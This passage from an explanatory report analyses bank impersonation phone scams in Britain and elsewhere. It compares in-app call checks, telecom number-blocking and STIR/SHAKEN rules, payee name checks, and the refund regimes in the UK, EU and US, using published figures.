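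1. A member of staff phones the customer through Monzo's own phone system.
2. The phone system passes details of the call to the app's systems in real time.
3. The customer opens the app during the call and looks at the status.
4. The app shows that Monzo is on the call, that it isn't, or that the phone is offline and can't check.

If the caller is a scammer, the first two steps never happen, so the app shows that the customer isn't talking to Monzo. The customer should then hang up and can report the call by tapping the status. Monzo could link the two systems easily because it had built both itself, as Burner explains in *Battling Impersonation Scams* (2024).

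Monzo's app shows whether the bank is on a call with the customer, but the customer has to remember to look. At first this status was in the app's privacy and security settings, which few people would think to open during a frightening call. Monzo's *Making it clear when we're on a call with you* now describes a banner at the top of the home screen.

Revolut (2026), another online bank, launched a version in January that starts the check for the customer. When the customer opens the app, it detects whether the phone is on a call, including a voice call in another app. It then shows a banner confirming that the caller is from Revolut or warning that they aren't. The customer can tap the warning for ways to report the fraud and protect the account.

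Revolut's customers still have to open the app to see the warning, but they don't have to think of checking. This helps against the "safe account" scam, because the victim usually opens the app to make the transfer and would see the warning just before paying. It helps less when the caller only wants a one-time code, which the customer can read from a text message without opening the app. The feature is active on iPhones, but Android users have to turn it on.

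Google, which develops Android, announced a third version in May 2026, called verified financial calls. Liderman (2026), in *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026*, describes these steps:

1. A call arrives that appears to come from a bank whose app is on the phone.
2. Android sends a query to the app.
3. The app reports whether the bank is really calling this customer.
4. If it isn't, the phone ends the call.

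A bank can also mark some of its numbers as inbound-only, meaning it never calls customers from them. The phone ends any incoming call that displays one of those numbers, then notifies the customer that it blocked a potentially fraudulent call.

Google's two descriptions differ on when the phone ends a call. According to Liderman, it does so if the app confirms that the bank isn't calling. According to Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*, it does so if the bank can't confirm that it is. If the app couldn't reach the bank, for instance because of a poor connection, the phone might let a scammer through under the first rule or cut off a genuine call under the second.

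| | Monzo | Revolut | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the check | The customer looks at the status | The customer opens the app during a call | A call appears to come from the bank |
| What the customer has to do | Open the app, read the status and hang up | Open the app, read the banner and hang up | Nothing |
| Which calls it can expose | Any call in Monzo's name | Any call in Revolut's name | Calls that display the bank's number |

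Android's version needs the least effort, but it covers the fewest calls because the phone has to recognise the number.

The British consumer organisation Which? reports in *New Nationwide call checker tool* that Starling and Nationwide, two other British banks, also show in their apps whether their staff are on the call. Barclays customers can instead ask the caller to send a secure notification to their Barclays app, which a scammer shouldn't be able to do.

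A message that the bank isn't on the call is strong evidence of a scam. A message that it is on the call may be slightly weaker evidence that the call is genuine, because a criminal could be phoning the bank at that moment and posing as the customer. The banks' public descriptions don't explain how they rule this out.

### What a phone company's signature proves

In the US, phone companies check calls in five steps under a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator, required them to introduce caller authentication by 30 June 2021, according to an Ofcom document quoted in Commsrisk's *Yet More Disinformation Spread about STIR/SHAKEN and the UK*.

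1. The caller's phone company receives the call and the number that the caller wants to display.
2. The company chooses one of three levels of attestation, depending on how much it knows about the caller and the number.
3. It signs a short record of the call with its private key.
4. The signed record travels with the call to the recipient's phone company.
5. That company checks the signature with the matching public key, and checks that the record is recent and describes this call.

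In the notation used earlier for passkeys, the signature is

s = Sign(private key, calling number, called number, time, level)

The levels have the following meanings.

| Level | What the signing company vouches for | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, and the customer may use this number | Someone calling from their own mobile |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use this number | An office phone system that displays a number from another company |
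| C (gateway) | Only where the call entered its network | A call from abroad |

A valid signature doesn't prove that the caller is a bank, because the private key belongs to a phone company. If a scammer rents a number under a false name and calls without disguising it, the phone company may sign the call at level A, which correctly shows that the caller is allowed to use the number. The recipient still has only the caller's claim that the number belongs to a bank.

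If the scammer spoofs the bank's number instead, an honest phone company would sign the call at level B or C. That signature is still valid, and the call may still go through. A careless or dishonest company could also sign a spoofed call at level A. Investigators could then see which company had signed it, but too late to protect the customer. Some calls also lose their signatures on the way because older, non-internet equipment can't carry them.

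Ofcom considered a similar system for Britain in its public consultation *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication* (2023). A research team at Warwick University responded that the effect on scams was unclear and asked for up-to-date results from the US and Canada. The team preferred a challenge-response method. The general idea is to send the displayed number a query that only the phone that really holds that number can answer.

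Ofcom decided in February 2024 not to go ahead with calling line identification (CLI) authentication for the time being. Ofcom's *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024) explains that foreign phone companies don't have to follow British rules, so most calls from abroad would remain unverified. A signature from the company that brought the call into Britain would only identify that company. Ofcom also expected the system to be complex, costly and slow to introduce, and thought that blocking certain calls could reduce spoofing sooner.

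### Blocking calls with false numbers

Every phone call carries two numbers. The recipient sees the Presentation Number, while phone companies use the Network Number to identify where the call came from. Phone companies can't block every call in which the two differ, because some differ for legitimate reasons. For example, a call centre that works for several firms may display the number of whichever firm it is calling for.

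Phone companies can safely block calls that appear to come from numbers never used for outgoing calls. Ofcom keeps a Do Not Originate list of such numbers, which belong to banks, public bodies and other well-known organisations, and shares it with phone companies. The list can't protect a number that a bank also uses to call customers, so the bank has to keep at least one number for incoming calls only.

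Phone companies elsewhere are also supposed to block calls from do-not-originate numbers but are "far from perfect" at it, according to Android Authority's *Google's building a better way for Android to protect more of you* (2026). Android also checks for inbound-only numbers on the phone itself, so it may catch calls that the network has missed.

Under Ofcom guidance in effect since January 2025, phone companies should also block most calls from abroad that display a British landline number. When BT began blocking such calls, it stopped up to a million a day in the first month.

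British mobile numbers are exempt, because a call from abroad may come from a British customer on holiday. A call over 4G or 5G normally passes through the customer's home network, which can check the number. A call over the older 2G or 3G may reach Britain without passing through that network, and the company that brings it in may have no way of checking the number.

Scammers seem to use this gap heavily. In early 2026 Ofcom asked mobile operators how many calls arrived from abroad with British mobile numbers, and how many their customers were known to have made while travelling. The first figure was about six times the second, so roughly five in six of these calls were unaccounted for. Some were probably legitimate, such as calls from self-employed people who use a virtual mobile number. But Ofcom thinks criminals probably make tens or even hundreds of millions of calls with spoofed British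 mobile numbers each year.

From 15 July 2027, British phone companies should withhold the number on any such call that they can't verify. This may not stop many people from answering. In Ofcom's February 2026 survey, 24% of phone users said they were likely to answer a call from an unfamiliar British mobile number, and 17% said the same of a withheld number. If people behave as they say, a scammer will have to dial 5.9 people for each answer instead of 4.2. The 41% increase in dialling costs little when a computer does it.

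The new rule will probably help more by stopping scammers abroad from displaying a mobile number the victim knows. It will also hide some genuine travellers' numbers. Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia instead have phone companies ask the customer's operator, as the call comes in, whether the customer is abroad. Ofcom says Britain has no equivalent system to build on.

None of these rules stops a scammer who has obtained a real British number. Ofcom fined one phone company, Tismi, £437,500 for leaving about 366,000 numbers open to misuse, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom fines telecoms provider over GBP 400,000 for number misuse*. The fine works out to about £1.20 per number. In September 2026, Ofcom opened investigations into two more companies, Vonage and Voxbone, over concerns that scammers and others were misusing their numbers (Ofcom, 2026).

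### Ringing the bank on 159

A call-back check doesn't depend on the displayed number, because the customer makes the second call. The usual advice is to call the number on the back of the bank card, but customers don't always have the card with them, and a web search can lead to a scammer's number.

In Britain, customers of many banks can check a suspicious call by dialling 159. They choose their bank when prompted by an automated message, and staff there tell them whether the call was genuine. Which? lists HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander among the participants. The number is short enough to remember, so customers don't have to look it up while they are frightened.

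The customer has to hang up and dial 159 themselves. If the caller offers to "transfer" them to 159, they will be connected to an accomplice. If the call came in on a landline, using another phone is safer, because some lines stay connected briefly if the caller doesn't hang up.

Scammers also persuade people to type a code that forwards their incoming calls to another number. This wouldn't affect a customer's own call to 159, but if the bank rang back, the scammer could receive that call. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, reports that from early December 2026 some Android phones are due to show a warning before such a code takes effect.

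### One scam over three kinds of call

Suppose a scammer abroad phones a customer three times, each time claiming to be from her bank's fraud team and telling her to move £6,000 to a "safe account". Her bank takes part in every check described above. The first call appears to come from the landline number printed on her card, which the bank never uses for outgoing calls. The second comes from an unfamiliar British mobile number, and the third comes over WhatsApp.

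| Check | The bank's number | Unfamiliar mobile number | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Originate list | Blocks the call | No effect | No effect |
| British rules on calls from abroad | Block the call | No effect yet. From July 2027, the number is withheld if nobody can verify it | No effect |
| STIR/SHAKEN (if the customer were in the US) | Should give a low level, but the phone may ring | Can give level A if the scammer holds the number | No effect |
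| Android's verified financial calls | End the call | No effect | No effect |
| Monzo's call status | Works if she looks | Works if she looks | Works if she looks |
| Revolut's banner | Works if she opens the app | Works if she opens the app | Works if she opens the app |
| 159 | Works if she hangs up and dials | Works if she hangs up and dials | Works if she hangs up and dials |

The first call probably never reaches her, because the phone network should block it. If it doesn't, her Android phone should end the call.

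The second call gets through because the scammer mentions the bank only after she answers, so nothing prompts Android to query the bank's app. The app's own check still works, because it depends on whether the bank is calling her, not on the number she sees.

Some criminals already call over WhatsApp, and British police have warned about WhatsApp video calls that show bank logos. The phone network's checks don't cover WhatsApp calls, which Ofcom's statement explicitly excludes. Android's check is for calls that appear to come from the bank's phone number, so it probably won't help either. The customer can still check by opening the bank's app or dialling 159.

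The automatic checks therefore work only on the first call, and the checks that work on all three depend on the customer. If automatic checks become common, criminals will have a reason to stop spoofing banks' numbers.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of a bank's customers have Android phones, 80% of those have the bank's app, and 60% of fake bank calls display the bank's number. Android would then end 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24% of the fake calls. If criminals switched to other numbers and only 10% of fake calls still displayed the bank's, that share would fall to 4%.

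The check could still be useful after scammers switch to other numbers, because an unfamiliar number is less convincing. If one person in 500 pays when the bank's number appears, but only one in 1,000 pays otherwise, each call from another number is half as likely to succeed. Counting only the calls that Android ended would leave out this benefit.

### Where the checks run out

Customers who bank in a branch or through a web browser have no app to check, and Android's feature doesn't protect them either. Many of them are probably older. They can still use a call-back check.

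Many banks have not joined Android's scheme. It started with Revolut and two Brazilian banks, Itaú and Nubank, and Pogorelec reported in October 2026 that Google was working with several banks. Availability also depends on the country and the phone company. The feature needs Android 11 or later, and the customer must have signed in to the bank's app. The phone's security settings show which of the customer's banks take part, but the page appears only if the customer has at least one app that supports the feature.

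The automatic check works on Android but not on iPhones. Revolut's customers are unusual because they still have a safeguard on iPhones, where the banner is already active. An Android customer who hasn't turned on the banner is protected from calls that spoof Revolut's number but gets no warning about calls from an unfamiliar number.

Scammers can also explain the warning away. Monzo tells customers not to believe a caller who blames a technical fault, or who claims to belong to a specialist team that doesn't appear in the call status. If Android ends a call, the scammer can ring back from another number and apologise for the bad line. The notification should make that story less believable if the customer reads it before answering the second call.

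A caller who claims to be from the police, like the accomplice in the firearms story, is harder to expose with this check. If the app shows that the customer isn't talking to the bank, the caller can agree. The customer would need to know that the payment itself is the warning sign. Monzo's page helps because it tells customers that the bank will never ask them to send money to a safe account or to ignore a fraud warning.

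Delaying the customer may help with any of these stories. A separate Android feature for banking apps shows a warning during a call and makes the customer wait 30 seconds before continuing, according to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*. The pause is meant to interrupt the sense of urgency. A scammer can keep talking during the pause, but the customer has time to read the warning.

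Someone who gets a call from the "FCA" has even fewer ways to check it, because the regulator has no app on the customer's phone. A Do Not Originate entry could help block calls that spoof a number the regulator never uses for outgoing calls, but it wouldn't stop a scammer calling from an unfamiliar number. Calling 159 connects people to their bank, whose staff might recognise the scam but can't check the regulator's records. The remaining check is to hang up and call the regulator back.

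### Why a realistic voice doesn't help the scammer

The in-app checks and Android's verified calls depend only on whether the bank is making the call, not on the caller's voice. Customers therefore get the same warning whether a scammer uses a perfect synthetic voice or reads a script badly. They also don't have to judge the voice themselves, which listeners did poorly in experiments.

Google uses the same approach for calls that seem to come from friends and relatives, where voice cloning is more of a threat. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes a feature that Google began to introduce in June. When a user's sister calls, for example, her phone sends an encrypted confirmation to the user's phone. If a call displays her number but no confirmation arrives, the user's phone queries hers. If the reply shows that her phone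 isn't making a call, the user sees a warning to hang up.

This is close to the challenge-response idea that the Warwick team suggested to Ofcom. It works only if both people use Google's phone app, and it can't check a call from a number that isn't in the recipient's contacts. A scammer could avoid it by claiming that the sister has lost her phone and borrowed someone else's.

Google's Scam Detection warns the customer when a caller uses speech patterns common in fraud, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. In principle, it could catch a fake regulator calling from an unfamiliar number, which the other checks can't. But a scammer can change the wording to avoid a warning, and a language model makes that easy. Checking the bank's records for the call avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on what the caller says.

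### How much evidence there is

Monzo has published the most figures. In 2024 it was receiving about 700 fraud reports a month through call status. Which? reported that the total since launch had passed 18,000 by early 2026. That is an average of roughly 490 to 720 a month, depending on when in 2023 the feature started, so there is no sign that its use has grown much.

Many of the customers who made these reports would have hung up even without call status, so the reports outnumber the thefts prevented. At 700 a month, Monzo would receive 8,400 reports a year, but all British banks together recorded only 6,016 successful scams by people posing as police or bank staff in 2025. Call status at Monzo is very unlikely to have prevented more thefts than customers of all the banks suffered.

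The other results are vaguer. A Banco do Brasil executive quoted by Pogorelec said the bank's work with Google had "already delivered meaningful results", but gave no figures. Google says the warning with the 30-second pause helped thousands of people in Britain end calls that could have cost them a lot of money, but doesn't say how many of those calls were scams. Revolut made its announcement on launch day, so it had no results to report.

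No one seems to have independently evaluated any of these features. The fall in British bank impersonation cases since 2021 is weak evidence that they work, because it began before Monzo launched call status, and the Revolut and Android features arrived only in 2026.

A large bank could measure the effect of a call check by turning it on for a random half of its customers. Suppose each half contains a million people, and one customer in 10,000 loses money to a fake bank call each year. The bank would expect about 100 victims in the half without the check. If the other half had 70, a difference that large would arise about 2% of the time if the check had no effect. Revolut has 12 million customers in Britain, and this test would need two million.

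## Payment checks and refunds in Britain and elsewhere

Even after a scammer has convinced a customer, the customer's bank or the receiving bank may be able to stop the payment. British banks check the payee's name, show warnings and sometimes hold a payment. Since October 2024 they have also had to refund most victims of authorised payment scams, which gives them a financial reason to make the checks work.

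### Comparing the name with the account

When a customer in Britain pays someone new, the bank runs a check called Confirmation of Payee.

1. The customer enters the payee's name, account number and sort code, which identifies the payee's bank.
2. The customer's bank sends these details to the payee's bank.
3. The payee's bank compares the name with the one on the account.
4. The customer sees that the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match, or that the bank couldn't check it.

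Customers can usually go ahead even if the name doesn't match.

The check is most useful to customers who know whom they mean to pay. If a criminal sends false bank details in a builder's name, a mismatch can expose the fraud. A customer moving money to a "safe account" doesn't know what name to expect, so the caller can give the name of the mule who holds the account and describe that person as an account manager. The name then matches, because the check only confirms who holds the account.

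The name can also match if a criminal has used stolen identity documents to open an account in the customer's name. The payment then looks like an ordinary transfer between the customer's own accounts.

### How callers get victims past warnings and delays

Banks also ask what a payment is for, show a warning that fits the answer and look for signs of fraud. A British payment normally has to arrive by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the law has let a bank take up to three more business days to investigate if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

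Holding the first payment can also prevent later ones. Scams in which criminals posed as police or bank staff involved 3.2 payments per case in 2025, up from 2.1 in 2021, according to UK Finance.

Banks can't hold every payment that looks slightly odd, because scams are such a small share of the total. Scams took about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for everyday transfers, in the first year of the refund rule. That figure comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. (APP stands for "authorised push payment", a payment that the customer makes.) Suppose a bank holds half of all scam money and 0.1% of genuine money. Out of each £1 million, it would hold £58 of scam money and about £1,000 of genuine money, so roughly 95% of the money it held would be genuine.

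A caller who stays on the phone can prepare the customer for each check.

| Check | What the caller may say | Why the customer shouldn't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| The name doesn't match | The new account isn't fully set up yet | Banks don't protect money by asking customers to send it elsewhere |
| The bank asks what the payment is for | Give another reason, because the investigation is secret | A genuine investigator wouldn't ask a customer to lie to the bank |
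| The bank holds the payment and rings the customer | The bank's own staff are under suspicion | The police don't ask people to risk their savings in an investigation |

UK Finance describes a scam in which criminals posing as police officers ask the customer to join an undercover operation against fraud at a bank branch. This can make a conversation with bank staff, normally one of the best safeguards, part of the scam. It also makes asking customers the purpose of a payment less useful, because a customer who chooses "paying a friend" won't see the warning about safe accounts.

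Adding more warnings could make the problem worse. Grant Thornton's *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics* warns that frequent alerts can cause "alert fatigue" and recommends testing warnings in randomised trials.

### What the British refund rule covers

The refund rule protects individuals, very small businesses and eligible charities. It covers payments between British accounts made through Faster Payments or CHAPS, a system for large same-day transfers. It applies whether the criminal poses as a bank, a regulator or a furniture seller.

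The bank that sent the money refunds the customer up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received it bears half the cost. The sending bank can deduct an excess of up to £100. The customer has to claim within 13 months of the payment.

The regulator first proposed a limit of £415,000 and lowered it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. The Payment Systems Regulator (2024) said the lower limit would reduce the financial risk to payment firms and the risk of moral hazard, where people take less care because they are protected. The lower limit affects few people, since more than 99% of eligible claims are below it.

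A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a clear and specific warning without good reason. It can't refuse for gross negligence, or deduct the excess, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule excludes people who falsely claim to be victims, and ordinary disputes with a seller over the quality or delivery of goods.

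The rule doesn't cover international transfers or payments to crypto exchanges. This is a large gap, because a fake fraud officer can tell a customer to buy crypto through an exchange account in the customer's own name and then send it to a "secure wallet". Payments between a customer's own accounts don't normally qualify either, but they can if there is evidence that the customer didn't control the receiving account. A victim may therefore still get a refund if a criminal used their identity to open the "safe account".

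### How much victims get back

Banks returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, in the 18 months to March 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They closed 82% of all claims within five business days.

The 88% figure excludes claims that banks rejected, which were nearly a third of the total. Customers made about 438,300 claims, and banks accepted 301,500 as eligible. Frontier Economics instead divides refunds by nearly all confirmed scam losses over Faster Payments, and finds that the share refunded rose from 54% before the rule to 65% after it.

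The chance of a refund also depends on the bank. The share of losses returned ranged from 48% to 94% among firms that had signed an earlier, voluntary refund code, and from 21% to 45% among the others. Some of this difference comes from how firms record claims and how many of their customers' losses went to crypto exchanges. But one firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer hadn't been careful enough, while others never rejected claims for that reason.

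Victims of scammers who pose as police or bank staff do better on refunds than most scam victims. The averages and most of the percentages in this table are calculated from UK Finance's totals.

| Year | Cases | Losses | Average loss per case | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 21,177 | £90.9m | £4,300 | 57% |
| 2021 | 29,406 | £137.3m | £4,700 | 58% |
| 2022 | 16,948 | £109.8m | £6,500 | 75% |
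| 2023 | 10,594 | £78.9m | £7,400 | 78% |
| 2024 | 7,789 | £67.9m | £8,700 | 70% |
| 2025 | 6,016 | £55.5m | £9,200 | 80% |

The average loss nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, while the number of cases fell. Warnings may have stopped more of the small scams than the large ones, or criminals may have concentrated on customers with more money. UK Finance separately counts scams in which criminals pose as other organisations, such as government departments. It recorded 18,435 of these in 2025, with losses of £36.9 million, or about £2,000 each.

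The decline in scams by criminals posing as police or bank staff may have ended. Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* (2026) reports that such cases among the bank's customers rose by 4% in the year to June 2026, and were 18% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier. Cases involving criminals posing as tax officials rose by 63% over the year. These figures cover only one bank's customers, but Lloyds is large enough that they may indicate a wider rise.

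In the first half of 2026, UK Finance recorded 138,345 cases of authorised payment scams of all kinds, 25% more than a year earlier, and losses rose by 22% to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

### Refunds in the European Union and the United States

Current EU law generally requires banks to refund payments the customer didn't authorise, but not payments a criminal tricked the customer into making. A new Payment Services Regulation will change this for one kind of impersonation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. The rules apply only after a long transition period, so customers can't rely on them in late 2026.

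Under the agreement, a bank will have to refund a consumer in full if a criminal posed as that bank and tricked the consumer into paying. The consumer has to report the fraud to the police and tell the bank, and the consumer's gross negligence can rule out a refund. This right doesn't cover payments to a criminal who posed as a financial regulator, although the customer might still have a claim if the bank failed to carry out the fraud checks the regulation requires. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether a payee's name matches the account.

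In the US, the right to a refund depends mainly on who made the payment. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a federal law from 1978, protects customers against unauthorised electronic transfers, including those a criminal makes with a password or code obtained by fraud. The customer generally bears no more than $50 of the loss if they report it within two business days. The Act gives no right to a refund if the customer sends the money personally, even if a caller tricked them into doing so.

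Wire transfers mostly fall under different law, which can leave the customer with the loss if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure. This matters for account takeovers because criminals often wire the money away.

In the United States, Zelle, a payment network owned by large banks, has required its members to refund victims of some imposter scams since 2023. Citing a Senate investigation, *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* reports that the three largest banks that own Zelle refunded victims of authorised payment scams only 12% of the time in 2023, and victims of unauthorised fraud 38% of the time. The 38% figure is surprisingly low given the law, and may partly reflect disputes over whether customers had authorised the payments.

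Suppose a scammer posing as a fraud officer persuades a customer to move £10,000, or the same amount in euros or dollars, to a "safe account" in her own country. She isn't vulnerable, and she pays by ordinary bank transfer and reports the fraud the next day. The table shows what she could claim, and how that would change if the scam were slightly different.

| What happened | Britain | EU, once the new rules apply | US |
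|---|---|---|---|
| The caller posed as her bank, and she sent the money | At least £9,900, unless she was grossly negligent | The full amount, if she also tells the police and wasn't grossly negligent | No right to a refund under the federal Act |
| The caller posed as a regulator, and she sent the money | The same | No automatic refund | The same |
| The caller got a code from her and sent the money | A refund, unless she was grossly negligent | A refund, unless she was grossly negligent | All but $50 |

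In the first British case, if her bank deducts the full £100 excess, it and the bank that received the money each pay £4,950. If the "safe account" had been abroad, she would have no right to a refund under the British rule.

When two customers believe the same story, the American rule oddly gives more protection to the one who tells a stranger the code to her account than to the one who keeps the code secret and makes the transfer herself.

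### Does liability make banks prevent more fraud?

The argument for making banks pay is that they can prevent losses more easily than customers can, but won't spend enough on prevention if customers bear the losses. This applies especially to the receiving bank. It can see when a new account suddenly receives thousands of pounds from strangers, but before October 2024 it usually lost nothing when a mule used the account.

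In an invented example, a bank's accounts receive £10 million of scam money a year. If victims get 88% back and the bank funds half of those refunds, it pays £4.4 million. A system that cuts the scam money by 40% would save the bank £1.76 million a year, so it is worth buying at £1 million a year. If the bank were not liable for refunds, the system would save it nothing.

Paying half still doesn't give the bank enough reason to prevent every loss worth preventing. If the same system cut the scam money by only 20%, it would prevent £2 million of fraud but save the bank £880,000, which is less than the system's £1 million cost. The bank would therefore have no financial reason to buy it.

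British banks seem to have responded to the rule. One firm that hadn't signed the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls. The firm added ways to hold risky payments, clearer name-check messages and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

Frontier Economics estimates that scam losses over Faster Payments were 21% lower after the rule began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%.

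This pattern supports the argument but doesn't prove that the rule caused the fall. Firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next even if nothing changes, and some firms with weak controls might have improved them anyway. The worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best, relative to their total payments, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

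The effect of the refund rule is also hard to separate from that of the other checks. The power to delay payments took effect in the same month, which was also the regulator's deadline for many smaller firms to introduce name checks. Both measures fell outside the scope of the evaluation, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), a presentation of the findings. Some of the £73 million may therefore be due to these two measures.

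UK Finance reports that authorised payment scams rose by 19% in 2025. It counts scams when banks close the case, so an investment scam counted in 2025 may have started before the rule. Frontier Economics instead counted scams by the date of the payment. But its evaluation included only payments that victims reported within six months, so it misses many investment and romance scams, as UK Finance (2026) objects.

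The difference in dates doesn't easily explain the 25% rise in cases in the first half of 2026. About 69% of those cases were purchase scams, and buyers usually notice fairly soon that their goods haven't arrived. Frontier Economics also found that the number of scam payments was rising again by mid-2025, mostly in scams that took small sums. The rule may have reduced large losses more than it reduced the number of scams.

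For scams in which criminals pose as police or bank staff, the dates should matter less, since most victims probably discover the fraud within days. But about 80% of the fall in cases since 2021 had happened by 2023, before the refund rule began. The voluntary code may have encouraged banks to act earlier, and UK Finance credits publicity and payment warnings for the fall.

Some criminals may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that personal losses from international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses through crypto exchanges from £59 million to £153 million. Crypto scams were already growing before the rule, so it can't explain all of that increase.

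The international losses are large enough to turn the rule's estimated net benefit into a net loss. Frontier Economics puts banks' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams, that becomes a net loss of £10 million to £22 million. Frontier Economics also gives a more favourable estimate, which assumes that scams not yet reported fell as much as reported ones. The result then ranges from a net loss of £4 million to a net gain of £8 million.

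UK Finance says that refunds are "not stopping fraud" and wants technology and phone companies to help pay for prevention. This is partly banks asking others to share the bill, but the reasoning for receiving banks applies here too. Scams that started through phone networks made up 16% of cases and a third of losses in the first half of 2026, and a phone company usually loses nothing when a scammer posing as a fraud officer succeeds.

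### Do refunds make customers or criminals bolder?

The British data so far contain little evidence that people take less care with their money if the bank covers the loss, which is the usual objection to refunds. Banks rejected about 3% of claims over 18 months because the customer hadn't taken enough care, and only 2% in the first quarter of 2026.

Rejected claims are a poor measure of carelessness, though, because banks told Frontier Economics that the exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. A better reason for doubt is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, so it couldn't have led most consumers to take more risks. The effect could grow as more people learn about the rule.

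FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports a survey for the regulator in which refunded victims said they felt more vigilant, though this doesn't show that they would spot the next scam.

The objection that refunds encourage risk-taking makes more sense for purchase scams than for scams by callers posing as bank staff. Someone who buys a suspiciously cheap phone may accept the risk because a refund is likely. A customer who moves £10,000 to a "safe account" thinks she is avoiding a risk, so the prospect of a refund gives her no reason to send it. A caller could still use the refund rule to reassure her that the bank guarantees the money.

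People could also invent scams to claim refunds. Banks rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, but some suspect there are more fake claims than they can prove. A customer and an accomplice could fake a scam and split the refund, and the bank would struggle to tell them from a real victim and a money mule.

Criminals who carry out real scams keep the same amount whether or not the victim gets a refund. In the cost model, a refund doesn't change the share of people who pay, the average loss per victim or the share lost in laundering. Refunds could raise the share of people who pay if they made customers careless, but the evidence for that is weak. Refunds deter criminals only if they lead banks to stop more payments or freeze more mule accounts.

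The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult on changes in December 2026 and decide in May 2027, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026). It is considering clearer guidance on customer care and on payments between a person's own accounts, which could reduce the differences between banks.

### What cheaper impersonation changes

UK Finance says AI has created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026). Cheaper impersonation strengthens the case for payment checks, because a bank can notice a suspicious account or an unusual transfer however the criminal persuaded the customer. If criminals double their attempts and the checks stop the same share of payments, the checks prevent twice as much loss, while much of their cost stays the same.

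Payment checks can also cancel out the savings from cheaper calls. In the earlier example, a scammer who spent $0.40 per contact made a profit of $0.30. If banks stopped half of the victims' payments, the income per contact would fall from $0.70 to $0.35, and the scammer would lose $0.05. With losses of $10,000 per victim instead of $1,000, the scammer would still make $3.10 per contact after banks stopped half of the payments. Banks would have to stop about 94% of them to make the scam unprofitable.

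Language models may weaken some of these checks, however, because a scammer can use one to cheaply keep reassuring a customer through a three-day delay. A delay is therefore likely to work better if someone at the bank uses it to speak to the customer. Monitoring the receiving account doesn't have this weakness, because the scammer can't coach the bank that holds the mule's account.
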